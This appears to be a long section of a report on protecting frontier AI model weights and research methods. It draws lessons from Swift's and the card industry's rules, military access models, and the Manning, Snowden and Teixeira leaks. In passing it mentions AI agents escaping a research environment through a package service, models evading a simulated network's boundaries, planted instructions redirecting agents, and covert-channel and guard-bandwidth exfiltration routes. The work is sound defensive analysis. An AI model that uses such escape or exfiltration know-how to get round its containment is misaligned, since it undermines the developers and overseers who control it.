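| Everyone can read everything | 87% | 87% |
| Each project is open only to its 20 researchers | 9.5% | 0% |
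| The same, plus three reviewers who can read everything | 10.9% | 1.5% |

The three reviewers raise the risk to each project by less than one and a half percentage points. Their accounts would be attractive targets, so they should read the material on dedicated machines, without permission to change or export it. But closing the projects doesn't make break-ins rarer, and there is still an 87% chance that an intruder gets into at least one project in a year.

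Reviewers also need a way to raise concerns, and other employees need a way to reach them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at their second level, among the basic measures against insiders. A company should state in writing which safety questions staff may discuss and with whom, including people outside their compartment, so that staff don't have to risk their jobs to find out what is allowed. Even then, three reviewers can't read as much as 400 colleagues could, and they are likely to miss some things that a researcher from another team would have noticed by chance.

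## What banks and payment networks do

Banks have limited what one person or account can do for much longer than AI developers have, and many of their practices are now written rules. The rules for sending international payment orders date from a theft at Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016.

### How one bank's terminals moved $101 million

Bangladesh Bank kept foreign reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It sent orders for that account through Swift, a network that carries payment instructions between more than 11,500 institutions. The New York Fed relied on Swift's system to authenticate that orders came from Bangladesh Bank, but anyone who could log in to the bank's terminals could send orders that passed this check.

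Those terminals had little protection. The bank's four computers and four servers connected to Swift had no firewall or monitoring and were also connected to the open internet, according to ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*. The intruders got into the bank's ordinary network through deceptive emails and then moved to the terminals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The department accuses a North Korean government group, but no court has tried the case. Once the intruders had the operators' passwords, they sent nearly three dozen orders totaling $951 million.

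| Part of the attempt | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that failed | About $850 million | The money stayed in New York |
| Transfer to Sri Lanka | $20 million | Someone noticed at once, and the money came back |
| Transfers to the Philippines | $81 million | The bank had recovered $15 million by early 2019 |

The first two amounts follow from the 2021 US indictment, as reported in Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*, and the recovery figure comes from a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Like a stolen sign-in token, a forged order passed authentication, which identified the bank that had sent it but couldn't establish whether anyone there had meant to send it.

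### Swift's secure zone

Swift started its Customer Security Programme later in 2016. The programme's rulebook changes every year, and the 2026 version has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls, according to Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment*. The controls that apply to an institution depend on how it connects to the network.

The central requirement is a secure zone, which keeps the Swift systems apart from the rest of the institution and limits their access to the internet. Under Swift's 2022 guidance, reproduced in Securitm's *Access to the secure zone systems*, staff enter the zone either from a dedicated computer inside it or from their ordinary computer through a jump server, a hardened machine at the zone's entrance. Administrators and ordinary operators should have separate jump servers, and nobody should read email on them.

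Under the same guidance, the zone has its own login system, for the same reason that a weight enclave needs a second identity provider. Even the administrators of the zone's firewalls shouldn't depend on the company login, according to Securitm's *Overall design goals for implementing environment separation*. The banking precedent for separate logins is strong but not absolute, because Swift allowed mature institutions to keep a shared login if they protected it with other defences.

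Staff should use administrator accounts only for jobs such as installing software, maintenance and emergencies, and a less powerful account the rest of the time. Bottomline's *Swift Customer Security Programme (CSP)*, a supplier's guide to the 2026 rules, adds that administrators who connect to a firewall from outside now need a second login check. The 2026 rules also cover emergency accounts.

Most of the other 2026 changes cover connections across the boundary. New data flows between the secure zone and the first office system behind it must be encrypted, and the servers that join the two must meet 13 other controls. Older connections can probably wait until 2028, according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*. Ten years after the theft, Swift is still working to secure these linking servers, which are the same kind of service that OpenAI's agents used to escape.

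Akram explains in *SWIFT CSP 2026* that SWIFT's security rules exempt a test system only if it is fully separate from production and nobody can configure it to handle live payments. A similar rule at Microsoft would have covered the forgotten test tenant that Midnight Blizzard used to reach corporate email.

### Who checks the banks

Between July and December each year, every institution has to state whether it meets the mandatory controls, and an independent assessor has to support the statement. The assessor can be an outside firm or an internal department such as audit, but Swift's *Perform an Independent Assessment* forbids people from assessing their own work. An institution whose systems have barely changed may rely on last year's assessment once, but then needs a full one.

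BDO explains that when an institution admits it falls short, Swift keeps it connected but reports it to its financial supervisor and shows the result to the other institutions it trades with. Those institutions can then decide how far to trust its orders. Admitting a shortfall therefore harms an institution much less than losing access to the network would. Swift also picks some institutions at random for an outside assessment.

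The assessments seem to find problems. Deloitte carried out more than 200 in 2025, and 80% of the large institutions failed at first, while 10% still failed after repairs. Deloitte sells this work and its clients aren't a random sample, but these institutions had known the rules for at least a year and had good reasons to pass. An AI developer's belief that its boundaries work probably deserves no more confidence than these institutions' belief in theirs.

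### Smaller zones, smaller audits

The card industry gives companies a financial reason to divide their networks. Its security standard, PCI DSS, applies to any company that stores, processes or transmits card data. The standard doesn't require segmentation, but without it the whole network is subject to audit, according to WithPCI's *Scope of PCI DSS Requirements*, an unofficial copy of the standard.

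Suppose a retailer has 2,000 machines, and 40 of them handle card data. On an undivided network, all 2,000 have to meet the standard. If the retailer puts the 40 in a separate zone, and another 10 machines provide that zone's logins, updates and firewalls, only those 50 have to meet it.

A machine can be left out of the audit only if an intruder who controlled it still couldn't affect the security of card data. The backward search in an attack graph makes the same check. Login servers generally fail this test, so they stay in the audit. Encrypting card data doesn't remove it from the audit if the key is in the same environment.

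An audit of weight security could borrow this rule. If the company-wide identity provider can grant access to the weight enclave, the auditors would have to examine the provider, its administrators' machines and the help desk that resets their logins. If the enclave had its own identity provider, the auditors could skip most of that work, and the safer design would save the developer money. But the developer could also save money by wrongly declaring systems irrelevant. PCI DSS guards against this by requiring the assessor to check the company's list of relevant systems.

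Companies must test the separation between their cardholder data systems and other networks at least every 12 months and after any change to it, according to WithPCI's *If segmentation is used to isolate the CDE from other networks*. Firms that handle card data for others must test every six months and after any change. PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025) allows a qualified, organisationally independent employee to run the tests.

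For a research cluster, the requirement to test after changes matters more than the fixed testing schedule. Agents found a way out through OpenAI's rebuilt package service within about a day, and a test every six months would probably have missed it.

### Clark and Wilson's separation of duties

Most of these rules keep intruders out of a system. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson asked how to keep a system's records correct when its users are authorised. They argued that military rules mainly prevent disclosure, while businesses worry more about fraud and error. They turned two old bookkeeping practices into a formal model.

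The first is the well-formed transaction. Nobody edits the accounts directly, and every change goes through a program that someone has certified to leave the records consistent. A permission therefore has three parts: a person, a program, and the records on which that person may use it. The second practice is separation of duties, which gives the steps of one transaction to different people. A small company's purchases could work like this:

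| Person | Program | Records it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Amara | Order goods | Orders |
| Ben | Record a delivery | Deliveries |
| Chloe | Pay an invoice | Payments |

The payment program pays only if the invoice matches both an order and a delivery. If Amara orders goods from a supplier that doesn't exist, Ben has no delivery to record and Chloe can't pay, so Amara would need an accomplice. Clark and Wilson also barred whoever certifies a program from running it, which stops the person who writes the rules from using them to steal.

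The model works only if a different person controls each of the three accounts. An intruder who captures all three passwords can do all three jobs. Approvers can also share a weakness without knowing it. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although several people had to sign the transfer. The signers all relied on one supplier's web page, which the thieves had altered to show a harmless transaction. Two-person approval in an AI lab can fail in the same way if an intruder controls the page where both approvers read the request.

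### Brewer and Nash's wall

A consultant who advises one bank shouldn't read a rival bank's confidential plans. David Brewer and Michael Nash modelled this restriction in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). Their rule is unusual because a person's permissions depend on what they have already read.

Suppose a consultancy's clients are Bank A, Bank B and an oil company. The two banks compete, so they belong to the same conflict class. A new consultant may open any client's file. After reading Bank A's file, the consultant may never read Bank B's but may still read the oil company's.

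Secrets could still leak indirectly. One consultant might copy a secret from Bank A's file into the oil company's file, where a colleague who works for Bank B would see it. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash added a second rule, that a person may write to a client's file only if they can't read confidential information about any other client. A consultant who has read both Bank A's and the oil company's files can therefore write to neither. The rule exempts information that has been disguised so that nobody can tell which client it concerns.

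The reading rule would suit outsiders who work for rival AI developers, such as a contractor who repairs clusters for two of them. It could also keep any one employee from collecting all the parts of a valuable training recipe, because a researcher who joined one of two projects would be barred from the other. The writing rule would be much harder to work under, because a researcher who read the results of two projects couldn't contribute to either, and combining results is a large part of the job. Disguised information is exempt, but like the summaries that RAND's fictional Dr. Chen received, it may lack the useful detail.

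### DORA and the shared supplier

All these designs can fail through a supplier that many companies use. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, covers both access and suppliers.

DORA limits people's access to what their approved work requires. Under the detailed rules, firms must review access rights at least every six months for systems behind critical or important functions, and at least every year for others. Firms must also build their networks so that they can immediately cut off or isolate a part to stop a problem from spreading.

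A firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. Before it signs one for an important function, it must consider whether it could replace the supplier and whether it already depends too heavily on that supplier or on companies connected to it. It also needs a plan for leaving the supplier. These duties don't forbid such dependence, and a bank may conclude that it has no better choice.

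A single bank can't see how many others rely on the same cloud, so European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also run Anthropic's main models. But this oversight aims to keep financial services running and doesn't cover an AI developer's research secrets.

The register is the part of DORA most worth copying. Checking such a register against the identity provider's records could have revealed the supplier that Vercel didn't know it had. The plan for leaving a supplier is less realistic for a frontier developer, which can't easily find tens of thousands of spare AI chips elsewhere. The developer could still prepare to replace its identity provider or package service.

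### Did the rules reduce losses?

The evidence is limited and comes mostly from Swift. In 2021, Swift reported that the amount attackers tried to steal had fallen threefold in four years. An earlier study found that a typical fraudulent order had shrunk from more than $10 million to between $250,000 and $2 million, according to Treasury Management International's *Swift report gives new insights into cyber threats*.

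Intruders may be sending smaller orders because they have learned that large ones attract attention, rather than because it is harder to get in. FStech's *Banks making progress against cyber criminals* reports that Swift itself partly credited a change in the attackers' methods. Disruption Banking, a weaker source, found that attacks on Swift's users continued at a similar rate in 2019 and 2020. If both are right, the programme may have done more to limit each theft than to prevent break-ins, which would still be a smaller blast radius.

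Some thieves may also have moved to easier targets. The Bybit theft, which the FBI attributed to North Korea, took more than the total that thieves tried to steal from Bangladesh Bank.

Swift's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022) reports that 89% of customers, accounting for over 99% of the traffic, had attested by the 2021 deadline, but it gives no figures for money lost. A convincing test of the controls would compare losses at institutions that met them early with losses at similar institutions that met them late, but nobody seems to have published one. Even that comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the secure zone, because Swift introduced fraud detection and better information sharing in the same programme. For card data, there also seems to be no public study that separates the effect of segmentation from that of the rest of PCI DSS.

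The case for copying the secure zone therefore rests mostly on how it works. At Bangladesh Bank, the intruders could reach the payment terminals from an office computer. A working secure zone would have blocked that path or at least forced them to find another.

### What suits AI research

Weight storage resembles a payment system in useful ways. A few people need access, they perform a few kinds of action, and each action is important enough to justify a delay. Clark and Wilson's purchase example translates almost directly into the release of a model:

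1. The training team asks to move a model from the enclave to the public service.
2. The evaluation team records the fingerprint of the exact file it tested, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does.
3. An operator starts the transfer, and the release program proceeds only if the request, the test record and the file all have the same fingerprint.

Nobody may hold two of these roles, so a member of the training team can't replace the tested model with another version, and the operator can't release a model that nobody tested.

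Exploratory work is different because researchers keep writing new programs. Suppose 400 researchers each write five a day and certifying one takes 15 minutes. Certifying them all would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 full-time reviewers, and 15 minutes is probably too little to find a well-hidden flaw. Payment networks can also check whether an order falls within expected limits, since they know what an ordinary payment looks like, but an experiment that behaves unexpectedly may indicate either a problem or a valuable result. Certified programs therefore belong at the enclave's boundary, as in the SL5 standard's rule about signed code, while ordinary experiments need a zone where mistakes do little harm.

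Clark and Wilson's model also does little to prevent theft of information. Someone stealing money through a bank's systems has to change a record, but someone stealing weights or methods only has to read them, so separation of duties has to cover reading and exporting as well.

The largest difference is that a developer can't cancel a copied model, whereas a bank can sometimes recall a transfer and a card company can cancel a stolen number and issue another. Thieves ordered $951 million in transfers from Bangladesh Bank, but the bank lost less than a tenth of that because others stopped or returned the rest. A thief with a full copy of the weights, by contrast, has the whole model. But unlike half of the $951 million, half of the weights file is of little use to a thief, so a developer that interrupts a copy halfway can still save nearly all of the model's value.

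## What defence organisations do

Military rules mainly prevent disclosure, as Clark and Wilson noted, so they fit the theft of weights and methods better than banking rules do.

### Levels, compartments and locked rooms

The US government sorts classified information into three levels according to the harm its disclosure could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. To read a Secret document, a person must have both a clearance for that level, which follows a background investigation, and a need to know its contents.

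Defence organisations divide the material within a classification level into compartments by subject, such as one satellite or one group of informants. Each compartment has its own list of people who may read it, so a general with a Top Secret clearance can't open its files without being on that list.

Staff may read compartmented intelligence only in special rooms that an official has approved. Someone checks each person against an access list, visitors have an escort, and everybody leaves their phone outside. The SL5 standard's building rules are based on the rules for these rooms.

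### No reading up, no writing down

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the US research organisation MITRE, turned these practices into rules that a computer can enforce. Every person and every file gets a label, made of a level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. Two rules follow:

- **No reading up:** a person may read a file only if the person's label dominates the file's.
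- **No writing down:** a person may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the person's.

Suppose an analyst has a Secret clearance and belongs to one compartment, Harbour.

| File | May the analyst read it? | May the analyst write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast: Unclassified | Yes | No |
| Ship timetable: Secret, Harbour | Yes | Yes |
| List of informants: Secret, Orchard | No | No |
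| War plan: Top Secret, Harbour | No | Yes |

The second rule is mainly a defence against software, so it matters even when the analyst is trustworthy. A program that the analyst runs has the analyst's access, and without the rule a malicious program could copy the ship timetable into the weather forecast, where anyone could read it. The same rule would help with AI agents. If an agent had read a protected training recipe, the system would not let it write to a public forum, even if a planted instruction had persuaded it to try.

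The last row of the table looks odd because the analyst may add to a war plan without being able to see it. Bell and LaPadula's two rules allow this because they prevent disclosure, not tampering. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, published a model that reversed these rules to prevent tampering, so that trusted programs may not read untrusted data and untrusted programs may not write to trusted data. Under Biba's rules, an AI agent that had read a web page would lose the right to change production code.

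Neither pair of rules stops a program from leaking information through side effects. For example, a program could make a shared machine alternately busy and idle, and a program with a lower label could read the pattern as a message. This method is far too slow to leak model weights but fast enough to leak an encryption key.

### Moving information between networks

If the second rule were enforced strictly, information could never move to a lower classification. Bell and LaPadula therefore allowed exceptions for trusted programs, and defence organisations now use cross-domain systems, which inspect data and allow limited transfers between networks of different classification.

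The simplest is a data diode, a link that physically carries data in one direction only. A secret network can receive weather data through one and can't send anything back, not even a confirmation that the data arrived. When something has to leave the secret network, it goes through a guard:

1. The author submits the file, and a second person reviews it.
2. A program rebuilds the file in a simple format, which removes hidden text and earlier versions.
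3. The guard checks the label, the format and the contents against a list of what may pass.
4. It sends the file on and keeps a copy for later inspection.

Guards work best on data with a fixed form, such as a ship's position and the time. They are much less reliable with ordinary prose, because no program can recognise every way of putting a secret into words.

Incoming data needs inspection too. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton heads DISA, the agency that runs many of the Pentagon's networks, and is responsible for defending SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for information classified up to Secret. Under his plan, a corps commander may take risks with data inside the corps, but anything sent from there to SIPRNet must first pass through a security appliance (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). This lets the commander act quickly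 while keeping any mistake within the corps.

The military also requires two people for the most dangerous work. Under the US rule for nuclear weapons, each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. An organisation can easily assign a second person who lacks that ability. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain Pentagon cloud systems, supervised by cleared US "digital escorts" who often lacked the skill to tell what the engineers' commands did. Microsoft then stopped using engineers in China for this work.

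### When divided information hid a threat

By March 2000 the CIA knew that one al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Both men were among the hijackers on 11 September 2001, but the FBI began looking for them only in late August that year. An FBI agent in New York wanted to join the search, but colleagues said no because they wrongly believed that rules separating intelligence from criminal cases forbade it.

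In 2004 the 9/11 Commission identified a basic weakness in the need-to-know rule, which assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. This is also the main objection to compartments in AI research. The Commission didn't claim that sharing information would certainly have stopped the attacks.

The Commission wanted agencies to separate facts from their sources, so that more people could read the facts, and to make their databases searchable across agencies. Access would still be restricted, but the controls would apply to the data itself instead of to a whole network. Agencies made faster progress on sharing than on the controls.

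### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq who studied local militias. The State Department had put its embassy cables on SIPRNet, partly because of demand for more sharing, so Manning and hundreds of thousands of other people could read them. In 2010 she gave WikiLeaks several hundred thousand military reports and about 250,000 cables, including one about Iceland that was unrelated to her work.

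Manning could read files she did not need for her work and copy them to a writable disc. After the leak, the State Department disconnected its cable database from SIPRNet. The Pentagon disabled writing to removable media on most of the network's computers, although officials told the Senate in March 2011 that about 12% still could, for operational reasons. That October, a presidential order set up a government-wide task force on insider threats.

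**Edward Snowden** worked for a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii and had been a systems administrator. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of top-secret files. The House intelligence committee later said he removed more than 1.5 million files, a disputed figure. The NSA had not separated the ability to run a system from the ability to read its contents, so an administrator could collect files in bulk without a second person's approval.

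The NSA announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number by 90%. But when the Pentagon's inspector general checked in 2016, the agency had not extended stronger logins to all high-risk users, consistently locked its server racks, or effectively reduced the number of privileged users. It couldn't document how many privileged users it had started with because it no longer had the spreadsheet with the original count.

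Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The job gave him a Top Secret clearance and a login to the main top-secret intelligence network, where he read reports on the war in Ukraine that he didn't need for his work. He posted secrets to a Discord chat group, first as typed text and later as photographs of printed pages, until his arrest in April 2023.

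In this case a rule set the boundary, but nobody enforced it. Supervisors caught Teixeira taking notes on intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop, then found him looking at unrelated material again. The Air Force inspector general found that some of them deliberately failed to report the full facts, and the Air Force disciplined 15 people. After a review, the Pentagon ordered checks that people in classified facilities needed their access, the appointment of officers to track top-secret documents, and plans for systems that detect electronic devices in secure rooms.

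Each reform mainly dealt with the route the last leaker had used. Disabling disc drives would have obstructed Manning, but it would not have stopped anyone from taking paper documents. The reforms' overall effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the leaks they prevented. Teixeira leaked far fewer documents than the other two, which is consistent with bulk copying having become harder, but he may not have wanted more.

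All three leakers had passed a background investigation. Suppose 500,000 people can read a file and each has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 39%. Vetting that halves each reader's chance lowers this to 22%, while cutting the number of readers to 5,000 lowers it to 0.5%. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but for any similarly small chance, a large cut in the number of readers reduces the risk far more than better vetting does.

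### The Pentagon's zero-trust programme

Older military networks checked users at the edge and then largely let them move around inside. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) explains that the department is moving to zero trust on the assumption that an adversary is already inside.

The department published its strategy in October 2022. Its organisations have to complete 91 activities to reach the strategy's "target level" and 152 to reach the "advanced" level, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Unveils Zero Trust Implementation Guidance*. The deadline for the target level is 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027, and the deadline for the advanced level is 2032. The first entry in DoD CIO's *DoD Zero Trust Activities* is an inventory of users that clearly identifies those with special privileges, which is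 also the starting point for an attack graph.

The latest public department-wide percentage seems to be from February 2025, nearly two years ago. By then, the department's 58 components had together completed 14% of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). That took 28 months, and 31 months remained for the other 86%, so the components had to work about five and a half times as fast to finish on time. A slow start is normal when organisations have to buy equipment first, and Defense One's *Pentagon preps for end-of-year, zero trust blitz* (2025) reports that the programme's head was still telling them it was "time to buy" that September.

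The newer figures measure narrower things:

| Date | What officials or auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Major IT business programmes that reported implementing zero trust | 20 of 24 |
| April 2025 | Component plans, from a sample, that had all the required elements | 7 of 11 |
| June 2026 | Sites with Thunderdome, DISA's zero-trust system | More than 500 |
| December 2026 | Sites moved to DODNet, a network that replaces many older ones | More than 900 |

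The first figure comes from the congressional auditor GAO, the second from the inspector general, the third from MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities* and the last from MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*. DODNet had about 44,000 users in December, a small part of the department, and roughly 15 networks still had to join it. None of these counts measures how far an intruder would get.

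Even the percentage is hard to interpret. The Air Force found that "undefined criteria for completion" complicated its progress, according to DAF CIO's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*. MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats* reports that Alex Hornberger, a technical director at DISA, wants programme offices to concentrate on eight to ten activities. Hornberger describes zero trust as a way to limit the damage after a successful intrusion. Outsiders would probably learn more from a short list chosen for that purpose than from a score out of 91.

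Zero trust would have helped against Manning only if the cable about Iceland had carried a tag that the system could compare with the work of an analyst in Iraq. In 2025 the department was struggling in two areas, data tagging and identity management, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025). The 2027 deadline covers unclassified and secret IT systems, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for the top-secret network that Teixeira used.

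In November 2026, Reuters reported a break-in at Cloud One, a platform that runs scores of US Air Force applications on the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) cites one source who said the intruders had reached the control plane, the part that manages everything else. Reuters couldn't establish whether they took anything. A later Associated Press report, relayed by STL.News in *Air Force Cloud Breach Raises U.S. Security Concerns* (2026), quotes an unnamed person as saying that classified and mission-essential systems were unaffected. If both sources are right, the shared control plane widened the break-in, but the separation between networks limited it. The response also blocked updates to applications while serious new software flaws were becoming public.

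### What an AI developer can copy

Strict transfer points suit the weight enclave best. Code and data can enter through a diode, while a guard checks what leaves. If the guard lets each job return only 20 scores of 4 bytes each, an intruder who hid data in the scores would need 25 billion jobs to extract two terabytes of weights and 625,000 jobs to extract 50 megabytes of code, but only 25 jobs to extract a 2,000-character description of a new method. Researchers also need to see examples of what a model writes, and a guard can't check those nearly as well as it can check numbers.

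Administrators deserve the strictest vetting, because Snowden's case showed how much they may be able to read. A private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. It is more practical to stop administrators from being able to read the data they manage. Someone who maintains the weight store, for example, doesn't need its decryption keys. Under the two-person rule, the second person must understand the commands, so that person has to be another engineer rather than a guard.

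Keeping model weights on separate networks is also worth copying, but the number of networks should stay small. The US Air Force's chief information officer complained in 2023 that "we can't have 22 networks at Ramstein", a base in Germany, according to FedTech's *RMCS23* (2023).

The Pentagon's solution to having too many separate logins brings back the risk of a single shared login. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that DISA is looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity system, which DISA calls the "critical first layer" of its zero-trust design.

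Stanton thinks these defences also work against AI models that misbehave without hostile intent. Harper reports that, when asked about the Hugging Face break-in, he said the same defences keep such a system out whether or not the intrusion was deliberate. That is convincing for Hugging Face, which the agents attacked from outside, but less so for OpenAI, where the agents were already inside the research environment and had a valid credential.

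### What gets in the way

Clearances normally require US citizenship, but AI research in the United States depends heavily on people from other countries. The think tank MacroPolo found that about as many leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China as in the United States. A developer that copied the citizenship rule would lose many of its researchers. Defence organisations also find it difficult to give foreigners access, even when they come from close allies. MeriTalk reported that linking the Pentagon's unclassified sign-in system with Canada's was one of the Pentagon's harder projects of this kind.

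Governments can buy separate cloud regions from the big providers, staffed by people with security clearances and not connected to the public internet. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of the newest chips and usually takes them wherever a provider has them. It could ask for a small separate region for running finished models and accept weaker separation for training, but the provider's administrators would still need vetting, and the developer has little control over that.

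Military software traditionally needs an official's permission before it goes into use, which has often taken months. Since 2022 the Pentagon has also been able to approve the process that builds and tests a program, so that each new version doesn't need separate permission. This suits AI developers much better because research code changes many times a day, but it makes the build system even more attractive to intruders.

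Constant experimentation is the hardest obstacle, because under Bell and LaPadula's rules a result carries the compartment labels of everything that went into it. If a developer has 20 closed projects and each new experiment combines two earlier results from different projects, the first result may belong to two compartments, the next to four, and after five rounds a result could carry all 20 labels. Almost nobody would then be allowed to read it, unless the company admitted so many people to every compartment that the labels did little to restrict access.

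Defence organisations have people review material and lower its classification, often years later. An AI developer would need an answer within hours. It could let a small group of researchers with wide access decide which results may leave a compartment, and release a result automatically if they haven't objected by the next day. That default would let some secrets through, so the developer should use it only for ordinary results and require explicit approval for the few methods it most wants to keep secret.

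## Testing the boundaries and containing a breach

Banks and defence organisations have relied on access boundaries that their rules required but their systems did not enforce. A developer can look for such gaps by attacking its own systems, and it needs a plan for containing a breach if someone else finds one first.

### Four tests

The first test is to try forbidden connections, which a program can do every night. If the rules permit eight of the 30 one-way connections between six zones, the program tries the other 22, all of which should fail. It should also try indirect routes through shared services and present tokens that a system should refuse, such as expired ones. To test the limit on outgoing data, staff can put a two-terabyte dummy file in the weight enclave, start copying it out, and measure how long it takes for someone to question the transfer.

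Network boundaries need testing as well as design review. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test AI models. Its reviewers missed a router error that let the models reach internal servers from their starting machine, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A simple connection attempt might not have revealed the error either, because the models had to make their traffic look internal.

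In the second test, testers start from an ordinary employee's account and try to reach the weights. Their target should be a harmless marker file stored beside the weights, so the test doesn't expose the weights themselves. Starting inside saves weeks of trying to trick someone into opening an attachment, which a patient attacker will manage eventually. Few people should know about the test, because it also measures how the security staff respond. The testers can then repeat the test from a cluster job, a coding agent's account or a supplier's login.

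AI models can do some of this testing. In a two-week trial, AISI had frontier models look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform. The trial uncovered several real problems, which AISI fixed.

The third test uses decoy credentials, which are fake passwords and keys planted where an intruder would search, such as the wiki or the code. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so any use should raise an alarm. If an intruder finds ten credentials, two of them decoys, and tries five at random, the chance of missing both decoys is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or 22%, which leaves a 78% chance of setting off the alarm. Testers can use a decoy themselves and measure how long it takes someone to cut them off. Decoys can also reveal a coding agent trying credentials it comes across.

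The developer should repeat the tests after every major change, as the payment card industry requires for its own boundaries. A new cluster, supplier or shared service counts as a major change, and so does the release of a model that is much better at hacking, even if nothing inside the company has changed.

A clean test means only that the testers found no path across the boundary with the tools and time they had. Suppose they would find an existing path 70% of the time, and the developer put the chance that one exists at 50% before the test. After a clean test, that chance falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or 23%. A second clean test by an independent team lowers it to 8%. A repeat by the same team would lower it less, because they would probably miss the same things again. No clean test can rule out a path through an undiscovered software flaw or through a supplier that the test didn't cover.

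### What CISA's red teams found

A red team is a group that attacks an organisation, with its permission, to test its defences. The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs such tests and occasionally publishes the results without naming the organisation.

| Test | Starting point | How far the team got | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large infrastructure operator, 2022 | A foothold in the network | Several sites, and systems next to the most sensitive ones | Never |
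| Federal agency, 2023 | An unpatched web server and, separately, one deceived employee | Every Windows machine, and a partner organisation | Never in the first phase, about five months |
| Infrastructure operator, 2024 | A back door left over from someone else's security test | Central Windows login server in about two weeks; some sensitive systems | Only after CISA reported the way in; the operator declared an incident a week later |
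| Government organisation, 2026 | Four employees' computers | Central login system, sensitive systems and cloud accounts | Never |
| Water utility, 2026 | Three employees' computers, then one that the utility provided | Central login system and every employee's cloud email | 2, 10 and 20 minutes for the first three computers |

In the 2022 test, a second login check kept the team out of one key system, according to WTOP's *America 250* (2026). But the operator didn't notice the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. Industrial Cyber's *CISA red team shares key findings to improve network monitoring and hardening* reports that the operator already ran regular penetration tests, in which hired experts look for ways in. CISA (2023) described the operator's security as mature.

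At the federal agency, the team took over one enclave completely but couldn't get from there into the Windows network because it lacked Windows credentials. CISA reports that the team later obtained these another way and then showed that the crossing was possible. Only the lack of credentials had stopped the team, since the network itself didn't block the crossing. The enclave also held sensitive systems, which the team could reach for months.

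The two tests in 2026 are the most useful because CISA ran them at the same time with similar methods. At the government organisation, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that the organisation's staff looked at some real alerts, couldn't work out who owned the system involved, and marked them as false. The red team was reading the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

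The water utility did better because its staff knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, not because it had a bigger budget, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). After the utility isolated the first three computers, it gave the red team another one so the test could continue. The team then gained control of the utility's central login system, but staff stopped the team at a machine on the edge of the industrial network. That machine had no outgoing internet access, so the team's software couldn't run there.

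Each of the five organisations had at least one weakness that let a competent team get far into its systems. The sample is small and none of the five develops AI, but an AI developer should probably expect the same of its own systems until a test suggests otherwise.

### Containment as a race

An intruder needs time to cross each boundary, and defenders need time to detect the intruder and cut them off. If each boundary takes 6 hours to cross, and detection and response together take 24 hours, the intruder can cross four boundaries before being cut off.

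| Time to cross one boundary | Time for detection and response | Boundaries crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 24 hours | 4 |
| 6 hours | 12 hours | 2 |
| 12 hours | 24 hours | 2 |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 1 |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 24 |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 0 |

Suppose the weights are behind three boundaries that each take an intruder 6 hours to cross. The intruder reaches the weights after 18 hours, so a 24-hour response is too late. The developer could respond in less than 18 hours, make each boundary take more than 8 hours to cross, or add two more boundaries like the others.

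The thief then has to copy the weights, which takes 4.6 days over the 10-megabit-per-second link described earlier, even if they are compressed. The defenders therefore have more than five days in all. Code takes only seconds to copy, so fast response matters even more for algorithmic secrets than for weights.

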